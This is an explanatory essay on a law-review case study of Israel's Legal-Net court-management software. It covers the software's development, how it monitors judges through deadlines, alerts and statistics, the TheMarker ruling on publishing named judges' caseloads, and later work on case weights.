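# Amnon Reichman, Yair Sagy and Shlomi Balaban on technology in the regulation of judges

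## The article, its method and the management of judges in Israel

*From a Panacea to a Panopticon*, by Amnon Reichman, Yair Sagy and Shlomi Balaban, is a case study of the software through which Israel manages its judges. It was published in the *Hastings Law Journal* in April 2020. The software is called Net HaMishpat, or Legal-Net in the article's English. Judges in the magistrate and district courts use it to keep their calendars, read the parties' filings and write their judgments. Because all this work passes through one system, the people who run the courts can also see how fast each judge works and how many cases she has open.

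Amnon Reichman, Yair Sagy and Shlomi Balaban all belonged to the law faculty of the University of Haifa. Reichman was an associate professor and also a visiting professor at Berkeley. Sagy was a senior lecturer with a research fellowship at the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, and Balaban was a doctoral student. They wanted to know how the Israeli state came to develop such a system, what that history teaches about law and technology more generally, and whether and how the system affected judging.

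Reichman, Sagy and Balaban write about judicial management, by which they mean defining judges' tasks, assigning them and assessing how judges carry them out, as well as the conditions in which judges work. The term excludes salaries, which the law sets separately, and deciding cases on their merits. Most writing on computers and courts is about programs that predict how a judge will rule or use AI to help her decide. Reichman and colleagues set those programs aside, though they grant that some of the same worries arise in both fields. A management system can affect how long a judge feels able to spend on a case even if it never suggests who should win.

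### Who manages Israel's judges

Israel's general courts have three levels. Magistrate courts hear most ordinary civil and criminal cases, district courts hear larger cases and appeals from the magistrate courts, and the Supreme Court sits above both. Legal-Net covers the lower two levels but not the Supreme Court, which has its own system, or the religious courts. Interviewees said there were about 800 judges in all.

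These judges have tenure, and removing one is hard. Lurie (2023), in *The Invisible Safeguards of Judicial Independence in the Israeli Judiciary*, sets out the rules as they then stood. A committee of nine selected the judges: the President of the Supreme Court and two other justices, the Minister of Justice (in the chair) and a second minister, two members of the Knesset (Israel's parliament), and two representatives of the bar. Removing a judge required seven of the nine votes or a decision by a disciplinary court whose members were appointed by the President of the Supreme Court. The committee also decided on promotions, so a magistrate who hoped for a seat on a district court still needed its approval. In 2007 the President of the Supreme Court set up a two-member panel, which no statute mentions, to assess the rulings of such candidates.

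The Minister of Justice formally runs the courts, but in practice the President of the Supreme Court, whom Reichman and colleagues call the Chief Justice, has a large share in the work. Section 82 of the Courts Law of 1984 lets the Minister prescribe the courts' administrative arrangements and makes the Director of Courts, who heads the Administration of Courts, responsible to the Minister for carrying them out. But the Minister needs the Chief Justice's consent to appoint a Director or the president of any court. The law does not require the Director to be a judge, though every Director up to 2023 was a senior one. Lurie describes the office of Director as a "servant of two masters", a phrase the newspaper *Globes* had used to head a 2004 retirement interview with one Director, Judge Dan Arbel.

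The office has also grown. Lurie, Reichman and Sagy (2020), in *Agencification and the Administration of Courts in Israel*, describe how the Director gained new capacities and with them a new view of how to use them. They argue that the Director is now, in important respects, a regulator of judges, and that an assessment of judicial independence in Israel is incomplete if it leaves out the office. Most of this growth happened without any change in the law. Lurie's examples include directives on working from home and on sabbatical leave. In 2012, however, the Director formally received the power to move large numbers of cases from one court to another, with the approval of the Chief Justice and the Minister.

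The same few people wrote these accounts. Reichman and Sagy wrote the agencification study with Lurie, the three later published *A history of the administration of courts in Israel* (2022), and Lurie's 2023 article draws on both. The agreement among the accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

The court president is the manager closest to the individual judge. Court presidents allocate cases (mostly automatically), form panels, assign judges to the civil or criminal division, set working schedules and watch for delays. They also deal with judges in ways that appear in no statute. The disciplinary court can choose only from a fixed list of sanctions, from a remark to removal, that does not include temporary suspension. Lurie suggests that this is perhaps why court presidents, the Director and the Chief Justice turn to informal measures when a judge is slow or behaves badly.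 In one case reported in the Israeli press in 2022, a judge received a reprimand and a four-year delay on any promotion. Outsiders know little about these proceedings. The judiciary apparently regards them as management rather than discipline, which would explain why it does not think it needs the disciplinary court.

When a minister and a judge divide authority between them, the arrangement depends on their working together. Justice Minister Yariv Levin has boycotted the President of the Supreme Court since January 2025, according to Zulat's *Justice Minister Levin's Boycott of Supreme Court President* (2026). Zulat is an advocacy group that petitioned over the boycott, so it is a party to the dispute. It lists the appointment of judges to parole boards among the unused powers, and the Administration of Courts had requested six more judges for those boards by September 2025.

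### Independence from whom?

Judicial independence is a judge's freedom to decide without improper pressure, and discussions of it tend to start with politicians. In Israel during the pandemic, for example, the Minister of Justice held emergency powers over the running of the courts. Lurie (2021), in *Ministerial Emergency Powers Over Court Administration in the Israeli Judiciary*, argued that the power to declare an emergency should be clearly separate from the power to curtail the courts' work in response.

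A judge can also lose her independence to other judges. *ביחד ולחוד* ("Jointly and Severally"), a Hebrew study of relations between Israel's ministers of justice and its chief justices, lists four elements that an independent judiciary needs: individual, substantive, internal and collective independence. In the usual sense of these terms, individual independence is security in office, substantive independence is freedom to decide by the law alone, and collective independence is that of the judiciary as a body. Internal independence protects each judge from her own superiors and colleagues. Software like Legal-Net affects internal independence most directly, because the people who read its reports are mostly senior judges.

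Michal Agmon-Gonen's *Judicial Independence* (2005) is entirely about this internal threat. She was a magistrate court judge in Jerusalem and a former registrar of the Supreme Court, where she had supported the introduction of the court's computer system, so she was hardly opposed to technology itself. She worried about the effect of court administration on due process. Administrators had reason to push for speed. Newspaper figures she cites for 2001 give 1.2 million new files and 460 judges, or about 2,600 cases per judge. But her notes also mention a trial judge who refused a plaintiff an additional witness and gave efficiency as the reason. The dispute over efficiency is decades older than Legal-Net. Her notes quote Ze'ev Tzeltner, who complained in 1966 that efficiency drives aim at "grayish standardization and uniformity of mass production" in work that is individual by nature.

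The competing concern is judicial accountability, the duty of judges and courts to answer for how they perform. Tenure makes accountability more necessary, because voters cannot dismiss a judge who leaves cases waiting, and litigants suffer from the delay. Agmon-Gonen's notes also describe a complex case in which judgment came only after two years and eight months. The Supreme Court found that the judge had been wrong to hear and decide other cases before finishing that one.

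Somebody has to notice such a delay and act on it, and whoever can do so gains power over the judge. Lurie explains that a judge who wants to advance may try to show the Chief Justice that she reads the law as the Chief Justice does, or show the Director that she is quick, when she should decide by her own understanding of the law. This can happen without anyone issuing an order. Lurie counts the efficiency of judges as an important public interest and does not conclude that monitoring is wrong. Lurie objects to managing judges informally and out of sight, so that the managers answer to no one for their decisions.

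### The panopticon

The panopticon is a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, from which a single watchman can look into any of them. He cannot watch all the inmates at once, but they cannot tell whether he is looking, so each does best to behave as if he were always being watched. Because the design relies on the inmates' own reasoning, it would keep working for a while with nobody in the tower.

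Writers on surveillance have long used the panopticon as a metaphor for places where a few people can watch many others unseen. Reichman and colleagues apply it to judges, whose work software constantly collects data, a process they call the "technological gaze". A judge knows that her court president can look up her figures, but she may not know whether the president ever does. The metaphor fits only in part, because Legal-Net also lets judges see one another's caseloads, while prisoners in Bentham's panopticon could see nobody. The "panacea" in the article's title refers to an earlier time, when court administrators seemed to expect technology to fix nearly everything wrong with the courts.

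### What the authors argue

The article makes three arguments.

- **On the development process:** Legal-Net took its present form because an earlier plan to digitize the whole of litigation at once collapsed, which forced the administrators to build piece by piece and to consult judges as they went.
- **On attitudes to technology:** the policymakers approached software in four different ways, as an administrative necessity, as a means of command and control, as a platform that joins an organization together and as a carrier of values.
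- **On the effect on judging:** Legal-Net made judges far more visible to their superiors and peers, and it led them to see their work as one part of a production line for settling disputes.

The last of these is the most ambitious, since it concerns what judges think of their own job. Jordan Singer, whose work on the productivity of American trial judges Reichman and colleagues cite, reviewed the article in July 2020 for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship. Singer treated it mainly as a lesson in how organizations change. In Singer's reading, court leaders first designed a system that did not suit the courts, then designed a better one but failed to foresee how much it would alter them.

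### One case and ten interviewees

Reichman, Sagy and Balaban used documents from Legal-Net's development and interviews with people who had taken part in it or worked close to it. They report ten semi-structured interviews between 2014 and 2016, which followed prepared topics but left room to pursue an answer. Their footnotes, however, list twelve conversations with ten people, because they interviewed one of the designers three times.

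| Interviewee | Role | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yitzhak Ravivi | Director of Courts, 1994–1998 | February 2014 |
| Dan Arbel | Deputy Director, then Director of Courts from 1998 | February 2014 |
| Boaz Okon | Director of Courts, 2004–2006 | April 2015 |
| Moshe Gal | Director of Courts after Okon | February 2016 |
| Zion Caspi | Former Deputy Director of the Administration of Courts | March 2014 |
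| Shlomit Levy | Head of the division for court secretariats, Administration of Courts | May 2016 |
| Yarden Yardeni | Technology consultant to the Administration of Courts, member of the original design team | July 2014 (twice), November 2016 |
| Haim Gonen | Former member of the design team | May 2014 |
| Haim Ravia | Former head of the Israel Bar Association's computing committee | April 2014 |
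| Keren Weinshall-Margel | Founding director of the courts' research division | June 2014 |

Four of the ten interviewees were judges, and all four had been Directors of Courts, which matters when weighing the article's claims about what ordinary judges think. Reichman, Sagy and Balaban also telephoned Jeremy Fogel, a retired American judge, in 2019 for a comparison with the United States.

Reichman, Sagy and Balaban describe their approach as "disciplined configurative", a term from the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett. Such a study uses existing theories to interpret one development in detail. They justify studying a single case by saying that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined how a platform for managing judges comes into being. Without earlier work, researchers do not know which variables to compare across countries, and a survey of many court systems might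 obscure the details that would reveal them.

Legal-Net was itself a good case to study. It was one of the first comprehensive, cloud-based platforms a state had built to run its courts, possibly the first, and scholars had paid it little attention. Reichman, Sagy and Balaban name a 2008 article by Orna Rabinovich-Einy as the notable exception. Legal-Net's builders had also changed its design several times, which raised the question of what they had thought the technology was for at each point.

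Reichman, Sagy and Balaban say that their answer to that question is an interpretation. They found no sign that Legal-Net's designers followed an overall plan. The four approaches to technology are a pattern the authors saw in hindsight, and the people involved may not have described their decisions in those terms at the time. The authors hoped later case studies would show whether the same pattern appears in another country's courts.

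## From monthly reports to a new design: Israeli court systems from the 1990s to 2004

In the early 1990s the Administration of Courts had no reliable estimate of how many cases Israel's courts were handling. Clerks in each court kept handwritten ledgers of cases opened, motions submitted and cases closed, sometimes in pencil so they could correct them. They also periodically typed the openings and closings into the mainframe, a large shared computer in the IBM building in Tel Aviv. They had to stop entering data to print anything. The mainframe held the dates on which a case began and ended and whether it was civil or criminal, but not the stage it had reached, the motions within it or the location of its paper file, so nobody could tell an active case from a dormant one.

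The number of cases was rising, which Reichman and colleagues connect with mass immigration from the former Soviet Union, economic growth and a surplus of new lawyers. Dan Arbel, who became Director of Courts in 1998, told them that in the mid-1990s about 400 judges had 1.2 million cases, or 3,000 each. By the late 1990s the mainframe was crashing regularly, and the Administration's computer staff came to work each morning hoping it would last the day.

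Reichman and colleagues call the policy of these years the administrative approach. Officials turned to technology because they could not handle the caseload without it. They thought of it as neutral equipment for keeping an inventory of cases, word processing, and accessing the legal databases that private lawyers already had. Some courts found their own remedies. At the Supreme Court, Boaz Okon, a judge then serving as its registrar, oversaw the creation of a separate database in 2000. It gave Aharon Barak, the Chief Justice, his first trustworthy count of the cases filed, concluded and pending there, and he remarked that the court's system finally had a heart.

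### The first monthly reports

Arbel's stopgap for the other courts was the Courtrooms Management System (CMS). It connected courtrooms with one another, with judges' chambers and with the secretariats. The Chief Justice and the Director could now see how many cases were pending in each court, which judge had each case and what its status was. CMS soon began to malfunction too, and the courts used it only briefly.

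During that time, CMS changed relations between judges and their managers. It produced fairly detailed monthly reports on each judge's productivity, and Barak and the Director summoned judges whose figures were weak. The discussions stayed private. Reichman and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that judges saw these meetings as the start of stricter accountability. Their source here is Zion Caspi, who was in charge of the reports, so this account reflects the managers' perspective.

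Some judges complained bitterly. They also resented Arbel's "Focal Judge" program, in which one judge looked at each new case to find the core of the dispute and see whether the parties could settle. Critics said a second judge then had to repeat the work. Others took the complaints as proof that inefficient judges needed firmer control.

### Control through software

Arbel had already tried firmer control on a small scale. As president of the magistrate courts in Tel Aviv and the central district from 1994 to 1998, he used a program called the Performance Report System, nicknamed "Clouds" after its screen background. Clouds allocated cases among judges, taking account of their scheduling requests, and sent a notice when a judge had fallen far behind or a case had stayed too long in the pre-trial phase. But a judge could put off a deadline by entering a new reminder.

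As Director, Arbel wanted a nationwide system that judges could not sidestep. Reichman and colleagues call this the structural approach. It uses technology for command and control, or regulation by fixed rules that compel or block conduct. The new software would schedule hearings, distribute cases and make judges take each case through a set procedure.

It would also eliminate paper. Israel's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, set out Arbel's reasons in a 2010 report on the computerization of the courts. Several people could read a file at once, so no clerk would have to turn a lawyer away because the file was in a judge's chambers or lost. Lawyers could submit documents and pay fees from their offices, judges could work from home, and nobody could alter a document without permission. Most of these advantages were conveniences, and only the statistics and management information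 at the end of the list had much to do with supervising judges.

The Administration tested the paperless idea in a single courtroom. From May 2001, Judge Shmuel Baruch of the Ramla Magistrate Court worked in a "virtual courtroom" with experimental equipment that was not sold commercially. Staff scanned written evidence and photographed objects, the court record appeared on screen in real time, and cameras filmed the testimony. Baruch was far better with computers than most judges, yet he found that the equipment distracted him from judging. The technology was not yet good enough for a fully digital courtroom, and the Administration ended the pilot in late 2002.

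### The tender of July 2000

In July 2000, ten months before the pilot began, the Administration invited companies to develop, operate and maintain one system for all the courts. The requirements came from a 1996 plan by Niv Ahituv, a management professor at Tel Aviv University. They covered case registration, hearing dates, summonses, electronic filing, digital storage and statistics. The Israel Bar Association's computing committee, under the lawyer Ron Gazit, advised against the tender. The Finance Ministry, usually wary of risky projects, agreed to set aside a large sum.

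Only one company, Electronic Data Systems (EDS), made an offer. The Comptroller puts it at about 1.4 billion shekels, about 600 million more than the Administration's estimate. The tenders committee rejected the offer in February 2002. EDS asked the Jerusalem District Court to overturn the decision and lost in January 2003.

Reichman and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The first is that judges resisted the system. They had played little part in its design, and they saw how far it would reach into their work. It would allocate cases without letting judges override it. It could also lock a judge out of all other work until she had finished whatever the software classed as urgent or overdue, and her court president and the Director would know that she was behind. A judge who wanted another week to think about a hard case might have been unable to move on to an easy one. The tender's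 requirements, as Reichman and colleagues list them, do not mention this lock. Their account of it seems to come from interviews, so it is unclear how firmly the Administration had decided on it.

The technology was also immature, and much of what the Administration wanted was not on the market. Israeli delegations had visited Singapore, where the courts had already introduced electronic filing, but there was little experience anywhere with a system on this scale.

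Finally, the state reserved the right to add requirements to the specification as the work went on, so bidders had to price work that nobody had yet described. This explains the high offer and probably the lack of competitors.

The tenders committee said it had no budget for the offer. That explanation fits the open-ended specification best, with the immature technology adding to the risk. The judges' resistance would have mattered most when the Administration tried to put the system into use, but the project never got that far.

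### One module at a time

After the tender, the Finance Ministry took its money back, and three companies contracted to keep the old systems running. The Administration worked out what had gone wrong and concluded that it should bring judges into the design, stop trying to give them orders through software, build one module at a time, and tell companies in much more detail what it wanted.

The computer team had to find out how the courts worked before it could write a detailed specification, because nobody knew the routines of every part of the organization. It asked judges and administrators what they did, what they needed and what should come first. It made the most progress where opposition was weakest, in the civil and criminal secretariats and in the labor and traffic courts.

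Reichman and colleagues call this the managerial-integrative approach, in which technology is a shared platform that coordinates the parts of an organization. They argue that, through the consultation itself, people who had known only their own court or office learned about the difficulties of the others and began to feel that they belonged to one organization. This is plausible, but the claim rests on interviews with members of the design team, and only a few judges took an active part.

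Consultation left the hierarchy in place. The heads of the court system decided who could see whose information and who could override what, but now they had to justify those decisions to everyone else.

The design also had to suit people outside the courts. Okon, by then Director, presented it to two Knesset committees in February 2005. According to the minutes, he warned that even an excellent system could become a white elephant if prosecutors, police and private lawyers could not connect to it. Gazit, whose committee had opposed the tender, was also there and called the new system "fantastic". He was especially pleased that lawyers would not have to pay to use it. He said Okon had agreed to that, as had Arbel before him, though not at the start of Arbel's term. The software could also show a file in its old paper order, so that judges who disliked change could leaf through it.

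The Comptroller's findings make it doubtful that the Administration learned the lesson about detailed specifications. At the end of March 2004 it signed a contract worth 148 million shekels with three companies that already worked for the courts. The contract applied retroactively from January 2003 and had no binding specification attached. The companies had marked part of the old tender's requirements "acceptable" or "not acceptable", but had not described the system they meant to build. The sides agreed on an outline specification only in June 2004.

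The Administration had also avoided holding a new tender, on the ground that the companies would merge its existing systems, but they built a new system. EDS had predicted in its petition that the Administration would get around the tender, perhaps by carrying out the plan without one.

### The Barak-Okon principles

Okon joined the project after the tender collapsed, when the design team asked for a judge to work with. His influence was clearest from about November 2003, and in July 2004 he replaced Arbel as Director. He told Reichman and colleagues that he was only carrying out Barak's vision. They credit him with much more, since Barak wrote his judgments in pencil until he retired and Okon turned general principles into software.

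Designers who follow what Reichman and colleagues call the values approach accept that court-management software will favor some values over others, and they choose those values openly. Barak put transparency and accountability first. He believed reliable figures would show the public how hard judges worked and how badly overloaded they were, which would answer unfair criticism and give the Finance Ministry a reason to pay for more judges. The figures might also win the judiciary more autonomy.

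Litigants stood to gain as well. Barak thought that public confidence depended on courts giving judgment in reasonable time without compromising due process. He and Okon also worried about visible differences between courts. If one court takes far longer than another over similar cases and nobody can explain why, people may suspect that judges are hiding their inefficiency.

The two men also expected better figures to make management fairer. A court president could give new cases to the judges with the most room for them, and could explain why she had refused someone a sabbatical or permission to teach. Since CMS, judges had cared a lot about equal treatment. A judge whom the Chief Justice summoned over her figures wanted to know whether he had summoned everyone else with similar figures, and she could check this if judges were able to see comparable data.

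Barak and Okon hoped that judges who could compare themselves with their colleagues would want to do better than average. Okon was a district court judge and thought that any attempt to coerce judges would be costly and probably fail. He preferred a nudge, meaning pressure that leaves the choice open, and relied on judges' concern for their reputation.

Several plans followed from these principles. Okon wanted to map the life of a typical case in each field of law, stage by stage, so that managers could see what each stage cost and the public could see what to expect. He worked on case weights, measures of how much judicial work each type of case takes. He and Barak also wanted a central clearinghouse to receive every new case in the country and assign it to a judge according to workload and availability. To put the maps to use, Okon and his team later chose business process management software,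 which companies use to track production.

Okon argued for transparency at the Knesset, with a senior Finance Ministry official in the room. He said that few organizations could report what work was waiting for each employee, how long it had waited and when it would be finished, and that the new system would do this for judges. He blamed long trials on litigants and lawyers who were often in no hurry, a shortage of judges, and poor organization, which the software was meant to address.

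The software would require a target date for every task but let each court choose its own dates. Leah Ness, who chaired the Knesset's science committee, objected that courts used to trials of five years or more might choose generous ones. Okon answered that a court that committed to finishing a civil case in three years had already improved on one that refused to give any estimate.

Barak's argument also depends on how people read the figures. A long list of open cases may show that a judge has too much work or that she is slow, and a Finance Ministry looking for savings may prefer the second explanation. Barak and Okon may have been sincere about transparency, but they also had practical reasons to favor it. Singer notes in Jotwell that it strengthened the courts' claim to public money, and Reichman and colleagues add that the appeal to values helped disarm judges who objected to the system.

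### How far the four approaches overlap

Okon told the Knesset committees that the work was "like a relay race" and that the plan dated from Arbel's time. Shlomit Levy, an official who came with him, still had the name of the tender, "Mabat 2000", in her job title three years after the Administration had rejected the only bid. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Management of Court Processes Through the Legal-Net System* (2022) still traces Legal-Net to the idea of an "electronic file – paperless court", which was Arbel's idea.

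Reichman and colleagues identified the four approaches only in hindsight and accept that they are intertwined, but the approaches overlap more than their sequence suggests. Arbel was using Clouds to monitor judges' deadlines before he introduced CMS, so the structural approach did not simply follow the administrative one. CMS is their example of technology as a neutral necessity, yet it led to judges being called in to explain their figures. The clearinghouse belongs to the values approach, but it would have distributed cases centrally, much like the tender's system. Court leaders seem to have wanted order, control, coordination and fairness throughout, though their emphasis changed.

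The clearest change from the plan behind the tender to Okon's design was in how the system put pressure on judges. Software could have stopped a judge from turning to another case under the earlier plan, while Okon's design let her proceed as she thought best but allowed her superiors to see that she was late.

This change is partly why Reichman and colleagues think the failed tender helped Legal-Net succeed. The piecemeal work that followed also forced the Administration to set priorities. The consultation made judges and administrators more likely to accept the result and helped lawyers and programmers understand one another.

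Nobody can know how the EDS system would have turned out. By September 2009 the Administration had spent about 358 million shekels on Legal-Net, including operation and maintenance. That was roughly a quarter of what EDS had asked, though the two sums do not cover the same work. Legal-Net was then running in only about 60 percent of the courts, more than three and a half years after it was due to be finished.

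## How Legal-Net tracks a judge's work

Business process management (BPM), the method at the core of Legal-Net, comes from industry. The underlying idea that managers can study and improve a production process dates from the early twentieth century, and Toyota's production system is among the best-known examples. To use BPM, a company divides its work into small steps. For each step, it specifies what must happen, how long it should take, which steps may come next and whether the step may be repeated. It also defines what counts as a failure, so that the BPM software can send an alert. Once work begins, the software times every step and compares the result with the plan, for one worker or a whole plant.

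To divide court proceedings into stages, Okon took an office at the company building the software and spent hundreds of hours working through all of Israeli civil procedure and the main kinds of criminal procedure, including their less common paths. He produced forty-eight modules, which Reichman and colleagues compare to Lego bricks. Each module represents a stage of a typical proceeding, and in the BPM software each has permitted next steps and an expected duration. Some of the durations come from legislation, and the designers estimated the rest as rules of thumb.

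Okon checked his map with a few selected judges, but the team thought it impractical to consult judges more widely about how to build procedure into the software. So a handful of people decided, for about 800 judges, how long a stage should take when no statute set a time limit.

### A missed deadline

This case and its dates are invented, but the alerts are those that Reichman and colleagues describe. A woman sues her upstairs neighbor over a flooded apartment. The judge has heard the witnesses and closing arguments, and Legal-Net shows the judgment as due on March 1. On March 2 a notice appears in the judge's workspace, but she puts off the judgment because she wants to reread the engineer's report. In early April, a month after the notice, an alert is due to appear in the workspace of her supervisor, usually the court president. The design also includes a further level, at which senior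 judges can open the list of everything waiting for her, not only the overdue judgment.

In practice the system seems to have been milder. Yarden Yardeni, the consultant on the design team, said that the team hid the alert to the court president after judges objected. It is unclear whether presidents stopped receiving the alert or judges merely stopped seeing that it had been sent, which would be worse for the judges. As far as Reichman and colleagues know, nobody has ever used the level that opens a judge's whole list. But even with the alert hidden, a court president who looked for the overdue judgment could still find it.

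The judge may ignore any flag and manage the case as she thinks best, but Legal-Net reports and records every flag. She also cannot avoid flags by not scheduling hearings, because Legal-Net limits how many cases each judge may have "in limbo", with no hearing scheduled and no judgment pending, and sends alerts when she exceeds the limit.

A stricter rule is that a case can only move forward, so once the evidence stage has ended, the judge cannot send the case back to it in the system. Okon wanted to prevent the sort of evasion that Clouds had allowed. But suppose the judge in the flooding case realizes, while writing, that she needs to hear from the plumber. A flag would leave that decision to her, whereas this rule gets in her way. Reichman and colleagues mention the rule only in a footnote and do not explain what a judge does when she has a good legal reason to hear another witness. The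 rule is a form of command and control, although they present the rest of the system mostly as a nudge.

### Who can see what

Judges must write even their drafts in Legal-Net, and access to the resulting data depends on a person's position.

| Who | What they can see |
| --- | --- |
| Heads of the court system | All the data, including detailed statistics on each judge and comparisons between judges, courts and periods |
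| The judge herself | Her tasks, her alerts, her own statistics and the progress of appeals against her decisions |
| Other judges | The number and status of her cases, but detailed statistics only for a whole court or division |
| Lawyers | Documents, dates and decisions in their own cases, and whether the other side has opened a document |
| The public | Information about many cases on the website, and some figures on judges through freedom-of-information requests |

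At first, almost any member of the judiciary could look at almost anything in Legal-Net that was not confidential. Judges asked for limits, and the Administration restricted what they could see of one another's work. Legal-Net also records when one judge looks up another's cases. Barak and Okon had wanted transparency in every direction, but judges' superiors could still see much more of their work than their colleagues could.

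According to Yardeni, Legal-Net can also calculate how often a judge grants or rejects a particular kind of motion. This comes close to the merits of cases, which Reichman and colleagues leave out of their definition of judicial management. A court president can learn something about a judge's efficiency from how often she postpones hearings, but from how often she releases detainees, the president can learn something about how she decides. The article gives no example of anyone using this capability.

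### The TheMarker ruling

The public won access to figures on named judges only after a five-year dispute. In August 2009 Hila Raz, a journalist at the newspaper *TheMarker*, asked the Administration how many open cases each district court judge and Supreme Court justice had, and how long ago each case had begun. The state was willing to publish most of this judge by judge, but without names. In February 2010 an adviser to the Administration wrote to Raz that cases differ too much for their number to show how busy a judge is, and that publishing the numbers would be misleading. This was a reasonable point, but in the CMS years court leaders had themselves summoned judges over monthly productivity figures.

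The newspaper sued, and in April 2011 the Administrative Affairs Court in Jerusalem ordered the Administration to release the figures with the names. The court accepted that the numbers could not measure workload and that careless journalists might misuse them, but it did not think concealment was the way to deal with bad reporting. It also found no basis for the fear that litigants would use the figures to shop for a favorable judge.

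The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Israel rejected the appeal by five votes to two in *State of Israel, Courts Administration v. TheMarker* (2014). (Reichman and colleagues date the ruling to 2012, the year of the hearing.) Justice Edna Arbel (not Dan Arbel, who had directed the courts) wrote the leading opinion. The Freedom of Information Law lets a public body withhold information liable to disrupt its work. Arbel held that the disruption must be nearly certain, and the state had not convinced her that it was. She agreed that the figures left out many reasons why a case might take a long time. But in her view, a judge's great responsibility includes exposure to criticism, and she thought judges were strong enough to handle bad publicity.

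Justice Neal Hendel, dissenting, saw little benefit in adding the names. He thought publication would draw attention to the administrative side of a judge's work and almost certainly make many judges less efficient. Justice Elyakim Rubinstein wanted to publish the Supreme Court's figures first and see what happened before deciding about the district courts. The majority gave the state time to prepare by applying the order to figures from the end of the 2015 legal year.

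Arbel and Hendel disagreed partly about how judges would react, and neither had much evidence for their prediction. The ruling gave the public a right to see raw counts of cases, even though everyone in the dispute agreed that these were a poor measure of a judge's workload.

### Use and data quality

Legal-Net started badly. The courts' typists went on strike because they feared for their jobs, and at the court that ran the pilot the president had to sit in the secretariat and back up the system by hand. The Administration could no longer maintain the old system, so after eleven weeks it went ahead with Legal-Net despite its bugs. Moshe Gal, who followed Okon as Director, scaled back the rollout to fix the software and spent heavily on training. During this period, the Chief Justice and the Director began to see how useful Legal-Net could be for management. The Administration refined its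 reports, and the courts acquired internal guidelines on managing judges.

In 2017, according to Yardeni, Legal-Net had about 3,900 registered users inside the court system, of whom 2,700 logged in on an average day. In addition, 14,000 law offices had the smart cards needed to connect. Lawyers filed about 75 percent of their requests electronically, but the courts received only half of all their material that way. Interviewees also told Reichman and colleagues that fewer than a sixth of judges worked only with electronic files and that the rest printed at least some of their material.

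The State Comptroller of Israel later found much more manual work than the 2017 figures suggest. Clerks manually opened 1.8 million of the 2.6 million cases that began between 2017 and 2019, and 64 percent of applications also required manual filing. Part of the difference may be that Yardeni's 75 percent covers only lawyers, while the Comptroller also counted government bodies, which submitted about 95 percent of their applications and documents manually. At the time of the 2020 audit, the Supreme Court's system still relied on paper files. By then, the Administration had given up the goal of a paperless court and spoke of a court "with less paper". About two-thirds of users were satisfied with the aspects of Legal-Net that the Comptroller asked about.

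Clerks enter much of the data used to monitor judges, so their mistakes could affect a judge's statistics. The Administration had known since 2011 that clerks' entries on the type of application, the length of proceedings and the reason for closing a case were not reliable enough, but it introduced procedures for checking them only in August 2020. According to Reichman and colleagues, some of the errors arose because the Administration, to get the system running, let clerks choose a plausible category and move on when they were unsure how to classify something.

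### Weighing cases

Even perfect records would not show how busy a judge is, since a search warrant and a murder trial each count as one case. Case weights are meant to solve this problem. In the mid-2000s the courts commissioned an index of weights, probably the flawed attempt mentioned in the letter to Raz, but it measured only time in the courtroom. Judges in civil cases spend more than half their time writing decisions, so the index missed most of their work. Legal-Net then changed how the courts classified cases, which made the index even less useful.

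Keren Weinshall-Margel, Inbal Galon and Ifat Taraboulos (2015), all from the judiciary's research division, built a better one in *Case Weights for the Assessment of Judicial Workloads in Israel*. They divided a case into events, such as a hearing or a decision on a motion. For each type of case they multiplied the average number of times an event happens by the average time it takes a judge, and added up the results. They illustrate the method with made-up numbers:

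| Event | Average number per case | Minutes each | Minutes per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing for a hearing | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Hearing | 3 | 90 | 270 |
| Deciding a motion | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Writing a judgment in a contested case | 0.25 | 420 | 105 |
| Approving a settlement | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Judgment where nobody files a defense | 0.125 | 15 | 2 |
| Technical closure | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
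| Total | | | 632 |

An average case of this type takes about ten and a half hours. The decimals are probabilities. A quarter of these cases end in a full judgment, so a seven-hour task adds 105 minutes to the average. To turn times into weights, the researchers gave the quickest type of case a weight of 1 and weighted the others as multiples of it. The study's English abstract in the law journal *Mishpatim* (2015) gives 101 types of case. Their weights range from 1 for search and entry warrants to 1,826 for severe crimes before three district court judges.

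Weinshall-Margel and colleagues took the average number of hearings and motions from the courts' computers. The computers had no reliable record of how cases ended, so the researchers drew representative samples of files and classified the endings themselves. For the length of hearings, they used regression, a statistical method, to estimate from all of the judges' hearing days in one year how much time each type of case added. For preparation and writing time, they relied on the joint estimates of 51 judges. For most types of case, they still could not separate preliminary hearings from the hearing of evidence, or requests for a postponement from weightier motions.

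Weighting the cases confirmed that simple counts are misleading. Detention cases in the magistrate courts made up 21 percent of closed cases but only 3 percent of the work, while civil trials in the district courts made up 1 percent of cases and 8 percent of the work. The researchers also calculated that the average judge or registrar spent about ten hours a day on cases alone, assuming 200 working days a year. Barak had hoped to show the Finance Ministry this kind of figure, although it depends partly on judges' own estimates of how long their work takes.

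The weights describe how judges work now, which may not be how they ought to work. If overloaded traffic judges rush their cases, traffic cases get a low weight, and allocating judges by weight will keep the traffic judges overloaded. The weights also leave out emotional strain. A judge who hears murder and rape cases asked the researchers why they counted her hours in court but not her sleepless nights.

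Weinshall-Margel and colleagues were most cautious about applying the weights to individual judges. Some courts give the hardest cases of each type to senior judges, who would then look less busy than they are. A judge who spends the day taking guilty pleas can close many criminal cases and appear to carry a very heavy load, while colleagues who hear contested trials appear to do little. Some civil cases also end before any judge receives them. For these reasons, the researchers wrote that the index could not replace a court president's knowledge of her judges.

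According to Reichman and colleagues, the Administration first intended the weights to inform budget talks, resource allocation and debates about procedural reform. It later planned to use them also to tell individual judges how much work they should complete in a given period. The source is a June 2014 interview with Weinshall-Margel, conducted before she published her own warning. The article does not report that any judge had received a work target.

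### Measuring judges or courts

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, compared systems of this kind in its *Study on Workload Measurement Systems in Courts* (2025). Twenty-one of the 24 states that answered its questionnaire had one, and CEPEJ examined seven in depth. Israel was not among the 24. CEPEJ distinguishes systems that balance resources between courts from systems that distribute work among individual judges or monitor their performance, though some do both.

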